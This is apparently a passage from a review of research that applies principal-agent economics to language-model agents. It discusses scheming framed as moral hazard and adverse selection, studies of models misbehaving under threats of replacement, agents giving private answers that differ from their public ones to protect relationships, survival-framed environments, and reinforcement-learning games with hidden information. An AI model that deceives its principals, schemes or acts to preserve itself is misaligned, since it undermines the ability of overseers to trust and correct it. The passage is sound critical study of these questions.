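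For example, suppose an employer can't see whether a gold miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a find worth $2,000 from one-third to two-thirds. Without a find, the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the employer expects $1,000 before wages. If the employer pays a $100 bonus for a find and the miner works hard, the expected profit rises to about $1,433. Working hard then adds about $33 to the miner's expected pay, so the bonus works if the miner would make the effort for less than that.

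Economists call this problem of hidden actions moral hazard. In adverse selection, the agent hides what kind of agent it is before the principal hires it, as a seller might hide a used car's faults. Rauba and colleagues apply both ideas to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues an objective that its principal doesn't share. Moral hazard covers a model that quietly works against its supervisor, and adverse selection covers one that behaves well to win trust and exploit it later.

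Their argument that agents have private information is fairly strong. Each agent works from its own instructions and results, its supervisor can't easily interpret its weights, and its explanation may leave out much of its reasoning. A supervisor that read everything would lose much of the benefit of delegating. But the economists' remedies are harder to apply to language-model agents, because a bonus, like the payments between agents described earlier, works only if the agent values it.

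The evidence that the agents have independent objectives is weaker. Rauba and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues for the claim that models have developed final goals "never explicitly instilled" in them. Rauba and colleagues later attribute conflicting objectives to preferences acquired in training or to goals in the prompt. The principal may not want an objective from either source, but that doesn't mean the agent generated it independently.

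They also cite a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, in which models faced simulated threats of replacement or conflicts between goals. By their account, misaligned behaviour was avoidable only when neither was present. This suggests that the situation helped to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the models had a standing goal of self-preservation before the researchers threatened them. The principal-agent theory doesn't require such a goal, since hidden and conflicting objectives can cause trouble wherever they come from.

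A more direct experiment left the objective out of the prompt. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents discuss decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript for publication. The prompts described the agents' roles and relationship but contained no instruction to agree, persuade or maximise anything. At each turn, an agent gave a private answer, which it was told the other would never see, and then a public one. The study covered ten models and 750 discussions.

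With no added context, the agent under study took different sides in private and in public about 3% of the time. When the researchers added a reason for it to stay on good terms with the other agent, such as a future grant application, the rate rose to about 40%. Across models, that rate ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Added context that strengthened each agent's existing position had almost no effect, so the increase didn't come merely from a longer description.

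In some private answers, the models gave career risk as their reason for agreeing in public. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat these as answers to a different audience, not as the models' true beliefs. The experiment shows that an agent can act on an objective that its prompt only implies, although the researchers supplied the relationship that made agreement advantageous.

Other researchers have given agents more freedom to choose what to do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that were given no task and settled into one of three activities: building projects, investigating their own methods, or developing philosophical ideas. It attributes these patterns mainly to the models' training data and design. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* notes that an agent's prompt still limits its choice of goals, even when the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative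 impact in the environment".

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) comes closer to the multi-agent case. It places several agents in a grid where they lose energy and die when it runs out, but doesn't instruct them to survive. Describing a world where agents can die might still suggest survival as an objective.

### Language models that keep learning

A few researchers do update the models' weights. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models on rewards set by the researchers. Each model played against copies of itself, with each player maximising its own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models started out partly cooperative and became greedy with training.

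Another of their games, Trust-and-Split, includes private information. Two players divide ten coins, and each gets a secret rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. A player therefore needs to learn its partner's hand to know its own reward. The players exchange messages and then claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten coins in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

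If the player with the winning hand always gets all ten coins, the pair earns 100 per round, or 50 each on average. If both claim everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5. Players trained with standard reinforcement learning told each other their hands truthfully, then both claimed all the coins. They lost almost half of the possible reward because their objectives differed, even though they had shared their private information.

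Models trained on the sum of both rewards earned 49.9 each when they played together, but only 17.5 against a greedy partner, which earned 50.6. Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the partner's reward into account during training. It favours actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that don't when the agent has done worse. These agents averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy partners, which earned 30.0. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

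Training with Advantage Alignment requires information about how well each action turned out for the partner. The trained agents can then play without it, but agents that kept their rewards private throughout training couldn't use the method.

Training can also make a model better at working out hidden roles. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player at a time while the others stayed fixed. When they rewarded the player only for winning, its progress was erratic, and its average reward in Werewolf reached about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. When they instead rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for identifying the Werewolves from records of play, its accuracy rose from about 46% to 65%.

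This improvement required training on the true roles, and agents wouldn't have equivalent data about one another's private rewards. The results are also provisional, because Zhang and colleagues describe one of their learning curves as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

No published experiment yet seems to have had several language-model agents share an environment, choose their own goals and update their weights using rewards they generate themselves. In the training experiments, researchers set the rewards, while the agents that choose their own activities are not trained this way.
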